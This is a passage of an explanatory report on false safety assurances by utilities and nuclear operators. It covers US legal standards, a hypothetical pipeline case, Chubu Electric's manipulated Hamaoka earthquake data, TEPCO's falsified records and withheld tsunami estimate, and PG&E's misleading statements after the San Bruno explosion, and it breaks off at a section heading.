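# False safety assurances by regulated firms and how enforcement responds

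## What a false safety assurance is

A safety assurance is a statement by a firm to a regulator, the public or investors that a hazard is absent, small or under control. Companies that supply electricity, gas, water or nuclear power routinely give such assurances in licence applications, annual reports, shareholder filings and letters to people living beside pipelines. Some have given assurances that their own files contradicted or could not support. Governments and courts have responded with fines, damages, prosecutions and duties to disclose. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, extended the issue to companies that build AI models.

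In this report, a safety assurance is false if it does not match the internal evidence the firm held at the time (tests, records, estimates and staff warnings), whether or not the hazard was real. Between 1968 and 1973 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) applied for licences to build four reactors at North Anna, in rural Virginia, and failed to tell the regulator about a geological fault at the site. A licensing board found 12 false statements and imposed $60,000 in fines, part of the most severe penalties in its 13-year history, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). On review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found seven false statements and set the fines at $32,500. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that order in *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). Yet a related proceeding had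 already concluded that the company could safely build and run the plant there despite the fault.

### Five cases

A safety assurance can be false in different ways, and the legal consequences depend on which. The clearest case is when someone at the firm says something they know is untrue. Nearly any law on the subject covers this, but whoever brings the case has to prove what the speaker knew.

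A true statement can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. Patrick Thompson had taken out three bank loans totalling $219,000, but told a federal agency's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The statute prohibits knowingly making "any false statement" to influence that agency. The Court held unanimously that it does not cover statements that are misleading but true, and left the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words, in context, were actually false. Many other statutes expressly cover misleading statements, so whether a half-truth is unlawful depends on the wording of the particular law.

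Sometimes a firm says that something is safe without having checked and without any proof. US advertising law treats this as a wrong in itself, even if the claim turns out to be true. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim when making it. For a claim about safety features, that basis must be scientific evidence that qualified people gathered and evaluated objectively.

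An honest error is different, because the firm did look, had good grounds for its statement, and was wrong. Sincere belief alone does not make a false statement an honest error. All parties to the VEPCO case agreed that the company had believed its statements, but it still paid a penalty. The NRC did clear it on two charges that concerned a consultant's opinion. The Fourth Circuit explained that this was because the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent.

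The last type is a claim too vague to test, such as "safety is our highest priority". Lawyers call these claims puffery. According to a legal outline from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024), advertisers need no evidence for puffery, although the same words can become an objective claim in another context.

### Three audiences

A regulator relies largely on data from the firm when it decides whether a plant may open or at what pressure a pipe may run. The firm lays the pipe, hires the testing contractor and keeps the test charts. In a 2012 advisory bulletin in the Federal Register, the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), told operators to check their own files and report how many miles of gas line had adequate pressure records. It planned to use the totals to develop new rules.

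Nuclear law is unusually strict about false statements. The NRC held in the VEPCO case that a firm can be liable for a false statement without knowing that it is false, and that silence on issues of major importance to a licence counts as a false statement. The Commission reasoned that it needs full information to do its job. Its current regulation, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires the information a licensee provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

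A law's knowledge requirement is the state of mind the speaker must have had to violate it. The law may require intent, recklessness or negligence, or, as in VEPCO's case, it may have no such requirement. The difference can decide a case. While the NRC was penalising VEPCO under the Atomic Energy Act, the Justice Department considered the same undisclosed fault under a criminal statute and in May 1977 recommended against prosecution.

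Consumer law governs much of what a firm tells the public. The FTC's rules cover the advertising and promotion of products, so they apply more clearly to a utility's brochure than to its answer to a question at a town meeting. The agency looks at the evidence behind a claim and whether the claim matters to buyers. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* on advertising law lists safety among the subjects that matter to them.

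The main American provision for investors is Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a firm's other statements misleading. The Supreme Court clarified its limits in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3 percent. A United Nations body had adopted a 0.5 percent cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it later announced a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell 41 percent. The Court held that investors cannot sue under this rule over silence alone, only over silence that made something the company said misleading. It also repeated an older dictum that conduct covered by the underlying statute "must be fraud". Under other provisions, investors can sue over a registration statement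 that omits a required fact, and the securities regulator can enforce its own disclosure rules. Still, the kind of silence VEPCO was penalized for would often give investors no claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

### From evidence to sanction

Every assurance has a history, and the same sequence of events recurs in very different industries:

1. Staff or contractors produce evidence, such as a test result, a survey or an estimate.
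2. They pass it upward to the people who speak for the firm, or fail to.
3. Those people turn it into a statement.
4. A regulator, a customer or an investor relies on the statement.
5. Someone discovers that it was wrong.
6. An authority or a court punishes the firm, or does not.

The five cases differ mainly in what happened at the first three steps. A firm that never ran the test has a different problem from one whose managers hid the result from its engineers' test, but people relying on the firm's statement cannot tell which happened. Deterrence depends on the last two steps, because a fine has little effect if nobody expects to pay it.

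### How a utility earns its money

Who pays for a test or a fine depends on a form of price control specific to utilities. A gas or electricity network is usually a monopoly, so a public commission sets its prices. *Understanding Electric Rates*, a guide from the California Public Utilities Commission, divides the costs that customers bear into two groups. Customers pay running costs, such as labour, inspection and maintenance, with no profit added, while the company may earn a capped return on infrastructure. The rule that lets a utility charge its approved costs to customers is called cost recovery, and the approved total is called the revenue requirement. For California's three large electric utilities, that total was $42.1 billion in 2024, according to Cross, Momblanco and Colman in the commission's annual cost report.

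A utility makes its profit mostly by building infrastructure. The California Public Utilities Commission set the allowed return on shareholders' money at about 10 percent for 2026, so investing $50 million of that money in new pipe would permit roughly $5 million of profit a year. A utility may also profit by spending less on operations than it forecast.

The commission does not always approve the full increase a utility requests. In its 2023 rate case, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of the three, asked for an increase of $3.198 billion and got 40.9 percent of it, according to the CPUC's *Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) GRC Proceedings (Phase I)*. In November 2026, the commission let the company start collecting 51.5 percent of its next requested increase in January, subject to refund.

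Penalties, by contrast, fall on shareholders. After the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, the commission penalised PG&E $1.937 billion and ordered shareholders to bear $1.823 billion of it. So while customers normally pay for a pressure test that the commission has approved, shareholders pay the fine if the company only pretended to run it.

### Four questions, and a pipe

Four questions sort most disputed assurances:

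- What exactly did the firm claim?
- What did its evidence show on that date?
- Who knew?
- Would the truth have changed a decision?

The last question is whether the fact is material, meaning important enough to change what a reasonable regulator, customer or investor would decide. That decision need not be the final one. The geological fault at VEPCO's site did not stop the plant, but the NRC judged materiality by whether a reasonable member of its staff should consider the information in doing the job. A reviewer of reactor sites plainly should consider a fault.

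A hypothetical gas company laid a steel transmission line through a suburb in 1985. To pressure-test such a line, a crew fills it, usually with water, and holds it well above its normal pressure. The legal maximum operating pressure is the test pressure divided by a safety factor, so with a factor of 1.5, a test at 900 pounds per square inch (psi) permits operation at up to 600 psi. In June, the company describes the line as "tested" in a report to the regulator, a letter to residents and a filing for investors. It took that word from a database, but the paper file contains only a 1985 contract that specifies a test, with no record that the test took place. A records clerk had noticed this in March and told a supervisor, who told nobody.

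"Tested" is a claim of fact, and readers will take it to mean that the line passed and that the company can show that it did. The FTC reads advertisements similarly. A firm that says "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof it advertises.

The evidence falls short of that. Federal rules, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, oblige an operator to keep a record of each such test for the useful life of the pipeline, with the test pressure, the duration, the pressure readings and the name of the employee responsible. PHMSA's bulletin in the Federal Register adds that records must be traceable to original information about the segment, verifiable against a separate document, and complete, as a signature or date would show. The database entry leads back to no original, and the bulletin warns that transcribed records may contain errors. The contract could have corroborated a pressure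 chart, but there is no chart. None of this means that the pipe is weak, or even that nobody tested it. The company does not know. (An older line might get more lenient treatment: PHMSA decided in the Federal Register (2025) that operators need not hold this particular set of records for tests from before 19 August 1970.)

The clerk and the supervisor knew the statement was untrue, but the person who wrote "tested" did not. A prosecutor who had to prove that the writer knew would have little evidence. The nuclear licensing board was stricter with VEPCO. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, it refused to excuse a company whose employees, agents or contractors had failed to inform it, because excusing the company would defeat the safety purposes of the law.

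The gap is clearly material to the regulator. Under eCFR's *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation*, the current federal rule, an operator without adequate records for a line in a populated area must establish the safe pressure again. It can run a new test, commission an engineering assessment, replace the pipe or lower the pressure. To lower it, the operator divides the highest pressure the line sustained in the five years before October 2019 by the safety factor, which would take this line from 600 psi to 400. Operators must finish half of the affected mileage by July 2028 and, with some exceptions, all of it by July 2035. Residents would presumably want to know about the gap as well. Investors might not care about one line, but several hundred miles of such lines would be expensive to fix, and the commission might not let the company recover the full cost.

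As told, this is a claim made without checking. Small changes in the facts would move it.

| What the company wrote | What it had | Case |
|---|---|---|
| "Our records confirm the test" | The clerk's warning, which the writer had read | Knowing falsehood |
| "We tested this line in 1985" | A record of a test that the line failed, and no later one | True but misleading |
| "Tested" | A database entry that the writer never compared with the folder | Claim made without checking |
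| "Tested" | A complete, signed record with a fault in the gauge that no reasonable check would have caught | Honest error |
| "We hold our pipes to the highest standards" | Anything at all | Too vague to test |

When a firm wrongly reports that a pipeline running at 600 psi has been "tested", the regulator cannot tell whether the firm made the claim without checking or made an honest error unless it looks at the records behind the claim. Until someone checks those records or the pipe fails, the pipeline keeps running at that pressure and stays off the list for retesting.

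## Nuclear operators in Japan: altered data and withheld estimates

Two Japanese utilities presented natural hazards to regulators as less severe than their own files indicated. Chubu Electric, the country's third-largest power company, manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka nuclear plant. Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of about 15.7 metres could reach Fukushima Daiichi, but did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the March 2011 disaster. TEPCO had already lost its chairman and president in 2002 over falsified inspection records, so its later conduct is also evidence of how much a severe sanction changed its behaviour.

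### How Chubu chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its reactors have been idle since 2011. In 2014 and 2015, Chubu asked the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan set up after Fukushima, to review units 3 and 4 under stricter safety rules so that they could restart.

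Much of that review depends on the standard ground motion, which NEI Magazine describes as the maximum potential shaking a plant must be designed to withstand. Its peak is measured in gal, a unit of acceleration in which gravity is about 980. A lower figure can make earthquake-proofing cheaper and faster, as Jiji Press noted in *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

Nobody can record an earthquake that has not happened, so Chubu simulated them. Its technique combines many small synthetic earthquakes into a large one and uses random numbers for details such as where on the fault the waves start. Every run gives a different wave for the same earthquake, and the company needs a rule for choosing one to represent them all. Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriate Conduct in Setting the Standard Ground Motion* (2026) sets out the rule it described to the NRA in January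 2019:

1. Generate 20 waves with different random numbers.
2. Convert each into a response spectrum, a curve that shows how strongly the shaking would move structures with different natural rates of vibration.
3. Average the 20 curves.
4. Choose the wave whose curve lies closest to the average, adding up the differences for north–south, east–west and vertical motion.

This rule gives the company no choice in the result, but Chubu's staff got around it in two ways. From about 2012 they generated many sets of 20 waves (the report gives 100 as an example), each with its own representative wave, and picked the set they wanted. From 2018 they also chose a wave that was not the closest to its set's average, then selected the 19 others to make it look as though it was.

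In a made-up example, the simulated waves for one earthquake peak at around 1,000 gal on average. The averages of different sets of 20 vary slightly by chance, so someone choosing among 100 sets can lower the result somewhat. Someone who builds the set by hand can get 800 by starting with a wave that peaks at 800 gal and adding 19 others that also average 800. All 20 are real outputs of the simulation, so a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, even though the account of how the waves were chosen is false.

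Chubu began building sets by hand after the NRA asked for harsher assumptions in May 2018. The regulator told it to include an earthquake on A-17, a fault close to the site, and to assume that ruptures could start nearer the surface. Chubu moved the upper limit from a depth of 8 kilometres to 5. According to the company's report, staff found no suitable wave among the representatives of their existing sets. Although the earthquake was supposed to determine the design, they loaded every wave into a spreadsheet, kept those that fitted under a design curve for the plant, and picked from what was left. For some combined earthquakes they allowed waves up to about 1.1 times the curve, and checked their choice with the engineers responsible for the seismic design of the plant's equipment and buildings.

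In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted a maximum of 1,200 gal for the area around units 1 to 4. Chubu's presentation *On the Standard Ground Motion at Hamaoka* (2024), given to an expert panel in Shizuoka Prefecture, attributes that figure to a method based on response spectra, separate from the manipulated simulations, in which the strongest wave reached 1,173 gal. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for an anti-nuclear group, guesses that staff chose waves so that the simulations would not greatly exceed 1,200 gal. Chubu said in March 2026 that it had not yet established what a proper selection would have produced, so the true figure may or may not be higher than 1,200 gal.

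### How the NRA found out

In August 2018 staff in Chubu's nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents did not explain how the company selected its waves. Colleagues later said repeatedly that the documents should describe what the company really did, but nobody changed them. Whistleblowers reported the falsification in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

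The NRA learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025 and contacted Chubu that May. After the first meeting, Chubu staff told the company's president that they could answer the technical questions, and did not mention impropriety. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked to see the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. Within four weeks, the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain what those reports showed. Chubu told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026, and the NRA halted the review.

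In July, the NRA's secretariat reported that Chubu had rewritten data after the regulator's hearings began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. The contractor had selected favourable waves from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. "We suspect there was a cover-up," the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said. The company apologised and said it took the matter extremely seriously. The inspectors also found almost no records of how Chubu had set the standard ground motion, as Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

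Missing records made the cases hard to count. In March Chubu could confirm from documents that staff had picked the set they preferred from several in at least 105 of the 225 cases. Employees recalled building sets by hand in 80 cases, but documents confirmed only three, leaving 77 unclear. In September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the other 17 because it lacked material.

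The committee found that top management had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team handling the slow review, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation.

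### Withholding a licence

A nuclear regulator can punish a false assurance by refusing the permission the firm is seeking. In January 2026 the NRA discussed rejecting the restart and revoking the plant's installation permit, according to The Star's *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026). On 14 September, before the NRA had rejected either application, Chubu announced that it would withdraw both and that Hayashi and Katsuno would resign. Hayashi said the company would reapply after reforming itself.

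The NRA had still not announced a final sanction at the start of December. Zhang Jing (2026), in Xinhua's *Earthquake Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"*, cites Japanese media reports that the secretariat had put the violation in the most serious of four categories. The authorities expected to penalise the company by the end of the year.

The industry ministry issued a business improvement order, and Chubu submitted a plan in response on 26 November. The plan contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will check progress, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chubu Electric Submits Business Improvement Plan* (2026). Chubu also announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay, and said a former head of the civil engineering department would return half of two years'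 salary. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reported that the company did not punish Hayashi.

The lost application cost Chubu far more than these sums, and probably more than most fines would. *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reports that the company expects a special loss of about 380 billion yen, which would turn a forecast annual profit of 160 billion yen into a loss of 21.5 billion yen.

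Losing a licence is a weaker deterrent than it looks, though. If honest data would have made the restart too expensive, Chubu has mainly lost something it could not have obtained honestly. The sanction then adds little further penalty, and a firm that doubts it will be caught may still think the gamble worthwhile. If honest data would have passed, the manipulation was a very expensive mistake. In either case, the sanction came some 14 years after the practice began.

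Hamaoka's reactors stayed off throughout, but the NRA had come close to relying on the data. Kamisawa argues that it should have checked the supporting material itself. In November 2026 Kotaro Tatsumi, an opposition member of parliament, asked the NRA to run independent analyses in future. It declined, according to *Regulator Urged to Run Its Own Analysis* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata.

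### TEPCO's inspection records

The TEPCO scandal of 2002 also began with a tip from a former General Electric inspector, who told the Japanese government in 2000 that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi. Two years later the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, then the regulator, announced 29 suspected cases of falsified records from the late 1980s and the 1990s at the company's three nuclear plants. Many involved cracks in parts inside the reactors, such as the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. Staff had left cracks out of the records, hidden repairs or changed dates.

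Investigators then found a more serious case, in which staff had pumped air into the containment vessel of Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1 during leak tests in 1991 and 1992. These tests measure how much air escapes from the sealed vessel, so adding air hides a leak. The containment is the last barrier against a radioactive release. The agency ordered the reactor to stay shut for a year.

TEPCO also closed its other reactors for inspection, and by mid-April 2003 all 17 were offline. The shutdowns were only partly punishment, since the company also had to check the equipment and regain the consent of local governments. They still hurt TEPCO far more than a fine would have, and raised fears of blackouts in Tokyo that summer.

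Japanese rules at the time had no accepted standard for how much cracking a reactor in service could tolerate, and in effect required parts to stay as good as new. Engineers who judged a crack harmless faced a long shutdown if they reported it, and some persuaded themselves that a harmless crack did not need reporting. The government later adopted a standard for assessing cracks, which suggests that the engineers' criticism of the rule had some merit. That does not excuse the altered records, and it is unrelated to the air in the containment vessel.

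### The 15.7-metre tsunami

In early 2002 TEPCO told the agency that Fukushima Daiichi could expect a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. That July a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In August the agency asked TEPCO to simulate one. A company engineer described resisting the request for about 40 minutes in an email that emerged years later in litigation. The agency did not pursue the request.

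TEPCO did the calculation in 2008, as part of a safety review that the government had ordered for all nuclear plants. A subsidiary applied the research body's forecast and got a maximum tsunami height of about 15.7 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. In June engineers briefed Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before the company committed to any protective work. An internal document from September called tsunami countermeasures unavoidable.

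TEPCO did not tell the agency about its 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres until 7 March 2011. In 2009 it had shared a lower estimate of about 9 metres, based on an ancient earthquake, and the agency did not order any work. On 11 March the tsunami flooded the area around the reactors to heights of up to about 15 metres and knocked out nearly all the power for cooling. Three reactors melted down. TEPCO described the wave as beyond anything it had expected, and the public learned of the 2008 estimate from the press that August.

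TEPCO probably believed the 5.7-metre figure when it first gave it, but the figure became misleading because the company did not update it as the evidence changed.

The executives argued in their defence that the estimate was too uncertain to act on. The calculation was based on a real earthquake from further north, but assumed it would happen on a stretch of the trench with no record of one. The research body had given that part of its forecast a low reliability rating, and other official bodies had not adopted it for planning. On this account, the company was being careful when it asked the engineering society for a view. However, Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai plant further down the coast, raised embankments and waterproofed buildings in response to the same forecast.

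### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel, which can override prosecutors in Japan, forced a trial. Three men were charged with professional negligence resulting in death and injury: Muto; Ichiro Takekuro, who had headed the nuclear division; and Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former chairman. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. It treated shutting the plant as the only sure way to have prevented the accident, and held that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to do so. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

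In a suit brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court in 2022 ordered the same three men and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The court found the forecast credible and thought waterproofing the main buildings could have prevented the disaster at much less cost than a shutdown. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment. Like the criminal courts, it found that the forecast had not given the executives sufficient grounds to foresee the accident.

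These cases decided whether executives had to act on the estimate, not whether TEPCO should have told the regulator about it sooner. An estimate can be too weak to justify closing a plant and still be worth reporting. Under the American rule that the NRC applied to VEPCO's geological fault, the test would have been whether a reasonable reviewer should consider the estimate. Since it was more than five metres above the level of the site, it would surely have met that test.

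### Changing the evidence and leaving it out

| Question | Hamaoka earthquake data | TEPCO inspection records | TEPCO tsunami estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the firm claim? | Its wave was the closest to the average of 20 random ones | Parts had no reportable damage, and the containment passed its leak test | The site could expect at most about 5.7 metres |
| What did its evidence show? | Staff had picked the set or the wave | Cracks, and air pumped in during the test | Up to 15.7 metres, on a disputed forecast |
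| Who knew? | Engineering staff; managers who heard the warnings | Plant staff and some managers | Engineers and senior nuclear executives |
| Would the truth have changed a decision? | Yes: the NRA stopped its review | Yes: the agency shut a reactor for a year | Probably: the agency could have demanded protection or a faster study |

The last answer is the most contested. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that the tsunami was so much larger than predicted that a sea wall built for the predicted one would probably not have stopped it. But even if the outcome had been the same, the regulator would still have made a different decision.

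Altered evidence is easier to punish than a withheld estimate. The contractor's reports contradicted what Chubu had told the NRA, and the company could not sustain its explanation once the regulator asked for them. The tsunami estimate involved no altered document. TEPCO could say that its work was unfinished, which is nearly always partly true when a hazard is uncertain.

The reforms after 2002 dealt mainly with the kind of cheating that had caused the scandal. The government made the company's voluntary inspections a legal duty, required operators to keep the records and raised penalties. Even so, TEPCO did not disclose many older falsifications, or a 1978 uncontrolled nuclear reaction at Fukushima Daiichi, until 2007. The new inspection rules did little to make operators disclose a preliminary estimate of a future tsunami.

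The shutdowns may even have encouraged companies to withhold bad news. A former TEPCO manager told prosecutors that the company put off tsunami work in 2008 partly because it feared the authorities would make it stop the reactors until the work was done. The executives disputed this. If he was right, the threat of losing a licence gave the company a reason to stay silent. The example of 17 idle reactors also did not deter Chubu, whose staff were choosing among sets of earthquake waves within a decade.

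## Pacific Gas and Electric: missing records and public claims of safety

PG&E misled the authorities about its gas network in at least three matters between 2011 and 2017. After one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, it misled federal investigators about its pressure-testing policy. In 2013 it presented serious record errors on two other pipelines as a routine correction. For years it also told the state utilities commission that its crews had marked buried gas lines on time when, in many thousands of cases, they had been late. Courts and regulators penalised the company each time, with penalties from $3 million to $1.6 billion.

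### The pipe under San Bruno

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas transmission line called Line 132 burst in a residential area of San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. Eight people died and the fire destroyed 38 homes, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

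PG&E's construction drawings listed the pipe as seamless, with no lengthwise weld that could split, but investigators found welded pipe. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2011) of 3 January, the NTSB told PG&E that the burst section included pieces only about four feet long, with several types of seam weld and unknown specifications, which might be weaker than the pipe in the drawings. The NTSB later traced the fracture to one of these short pieces, whose seam was only partly welded. The flaw would have been visible when PG&E installed the piece in 1956.

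A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect, but federal and state rules exempted older lines such as this one. Without a test, anyone judging the pipe's strength had to rely on PG&E's records.

The company already had reasons to doubt those records. It had repaired a leak on Line 132 in 1988, and the paperwork would have shown that the pipe was welded. PG&E did not hand it over until May 2011, months after the NTSB had asked for all leak records for the line, according to testimony reported by Courthouse News. The company also knew of seam cracks from the line's construction in 1948, but ignored them when it assessed threats to the line. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) of 26 September noted that PG&E did not require its pipeline database to be complete and accurate. Inaccurate records had also contributed to a PG&E gas leak in San Francisco in 1981.

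In April 2011 PG&E acknowledged that the "seamless" entry was wrong. The company said the error had not affected its inspection of the pipeline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Error in Pacific Gas & Electric records didn't affect inspection* (2011). The state commission had not noticed the weaknesses in PG&E's safety programme. The NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said regulators had "placed a blind trust in the companies" they oversaw, ISHN reported.

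### The policy that PG&E called a draft

An old pipeline could keep running without a pressure test only while its pressure stayed below a set maximum. If the pressure rose above that maximum by any amount, federal rules required the operator to treat the line as high-risk and assess it. PG&E's written policy was to do this only if the pressure went at least 10 percent over. On a line with a maximum of 400 psi, the federal rule would apply at 401 psi and PG&E's policy at 440. The policy spared the company expensive tests on many of its oldest pipes, which ran through towns and suburbs.

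PG&E gave the NTSB a copy of the policy during the investigation. In February 2011, the company told the agency that pressure spikes, including one on Line 132 in December 2008, had been "within generous safety margins". The lead investigator, Ravindra Chhatre, later told a jury that an untested line had no such margin.

On 6 April 2011 a PG&E vice president, William Hayes, wrote to the NTSB that the document was only a draft and that the company had "no evidence this was ever approved". But PG&E had operated under the policy from 2009 until the day before the letter, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*. Chhatre did not believe the letter, and the NTSB asked PG&E to replace its liaison with the investigation. He said the agency had never done that before in his 18 years there.

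It is harder to establish who at PG&E knew the letter was false. NBC Bay Area's *Ex-PG&E Engineer Destroyed Written Justification of Company Pipeline Practices* reports that one retired engineer testified he had written a justification for avoiding the inspections and destroyed it when auditors did not raise the issue. Prosecutors showed that another engineer had passed the policy to a colleague in early 2010. In late March 2011, after learning that the NTSB had published the document with his name in it, the engineer told a co-worker he would "have to talk" with company lawyers, NBC Bay Area reported. He testified that the policy had not been in effect when he passed it on. Hayes, whose electronic signature was on the letter, testified that he had not written it, did not necessarily understand it, and had passed on what lawyers and internal experts gave him, according to NBC Bay Area.

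PG&E denied misleading anyone. A defence witness said employees had followed the chief executive's instruction "to provide the truth", according to KTVU's *PG&E's 1st defense witness denies misleading NTSB*. On the safety charges, the company argued that its staff had done their best with ambiguous rules.

In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of obstructing the investigation and of five of the 11 violations of federal pipeline safety law it was charged with. The jury found that the company had knowingly and wilfully broken the safety rules between 2007 and 2010. Prosecutors had argued that PG&E knew the records for its larger pipelines were inaccurate or incomplete and chose not to fix them.

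### $3 million and $1.6 billion

The ordinary maximum fine was $500,000 per count, but prosecutors could instead seek twice what PG&E had gained from its violations or twice what the victims had lost. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Charged With Obstruction Of The Investigation* put the alleged gain at $281 million, which would have allowed a fine of $562 million. Several days into the jury's deliberations, prosecutors stopped seeking the larger fine, which cut the maximum to $6 million. Robert Weisberg, a Stanford law professor, said that pursuing the larger fine would have meant a second phase of the trial with an uncertain outcome, according to Insurance Journal's *California's PG&E Found Guilty of Obstructing Investigators* (2016).

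In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson fined PG&E $3 million, the maximum for six counts, so the false letter accounted for only $500,000. He also sentenced the company to the maximum five years' probation under an outside monitor, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. PG&E had to spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes and complete 10,000 hours of community service, at least 2,000 of them by senior employees.

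The state utilities commission had already imposed a far larger penalty in April 2015, over the unsafe operation of PG&E's gas transmission system. The judges had proposed $1.4 billion, including a $950 million fine. In *Decision Different of President Picker*, the commission's president, Picker (2015), raised the total to $1.6 billion but cut the fine to $300 million and ordered shareholders to put $850 million into safer gas infrastructure instead. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* lists the rest as $400 million in credits on customers' bills and about $50 million for other safety measures.

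Utilities normally earn a profit on new pipelines, but PG&E would earn none on most of this spending. The penalty thus kept PG&E from passing costs to customers in the usual way, and it paid for work on the pipes. But it had little to do with what PG&E had told the NTSB. A company deciding whether to send a similar letter would look at the $500,000, the criminal record and the years of supervision.

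### The 2013 "Errata"

After the explosion, the commission made PG&E reduce the pressure in several pipelines and ruled on each request to restore it. In 2011 the commission warned that PG&E "must be fully accountable" for any claim that a line could safely run at higher pressure. That December it let PG&E run Lines 101 and 147, on the peninsula south of San Francisco, at up to 365 psi. A PG&E vice president had verified that the company had tested the lines and checked how they were engineered and built.

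On 18 October 2012, after a leak on Line 147, a PG&E employee noticed that some of the pipe was a different make from the one in the records. Colleagues confirmed this over the following months and concluded that the correct pressure limit was 330 psi. They reached the same figure for part of Line 101, where the company had based the limit on the wrong pressure test. PG&E said both lines were already running at or below 330 psi.

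PG&E contacted the commission's staff in February 2013 and discussed the errors with them in March, but did not file a formal correction until 3 July, the day before a national holiday. It called the filing an "Errata", a name normally used for small corrections, and wrote that the errors "do not raise a safety issue" because the pipes had passed their tests. PG&E's lead lawyer later testified that he had chosen the title and was responsible for the filing's content and timing.

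The commission's staff refused to accept the filing. In August two administrative law judges ordered PG&E to explain why it should not be punished. The judges wrote that the company had revealed "a substantial error" 18 months after the commission relied on its information, and that the filing could give the impression of "a routine correction". They also questioned the filing's timing. PG&E denied misleading regulators and said the pipelines were safe, Insurance Journal reported.

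On 19 December 2013 the commission fined PG&E $14.35 million. Of this, $11.45 million was for delay, at $50,000 a day, the maximum at the time, from 16 November 2012 until the day of the filing. The rest was for the misleading filing, according to KCET's *PG&E Fined $14 Million for Pipeline Ethics Violations*. In its *Comments of Pacific Gas and Electric Company on Proposed Decision* (2013), PG&E had objected to "multiple errors of law and fact" in the proposed ruling.

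PG&E appealed, arguing among other things that the commission had to prove intent to mislead. A California appeal court disagreed and upheld the whole fine. Justice Richman (2015) held in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* that a company could violate the commission's rule against misleading it without meaning to. The rule forbids misleading the commission "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law", which is broader than the federal statute in Patrick Thompson's case. The commission could punish PG&E for how it had presented the correction, even though the company's claim about safety may well have been accurate.

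The fine gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their errors. PG&E's own employee found the error and PG&E reported it, so a company that had said nothing might have paid nothing. However, most of the fine was for the months of delay, and PG&E would probably have paid much less if it had made a prompt and clearly labelled correction.

### Late tickets recorded as on time

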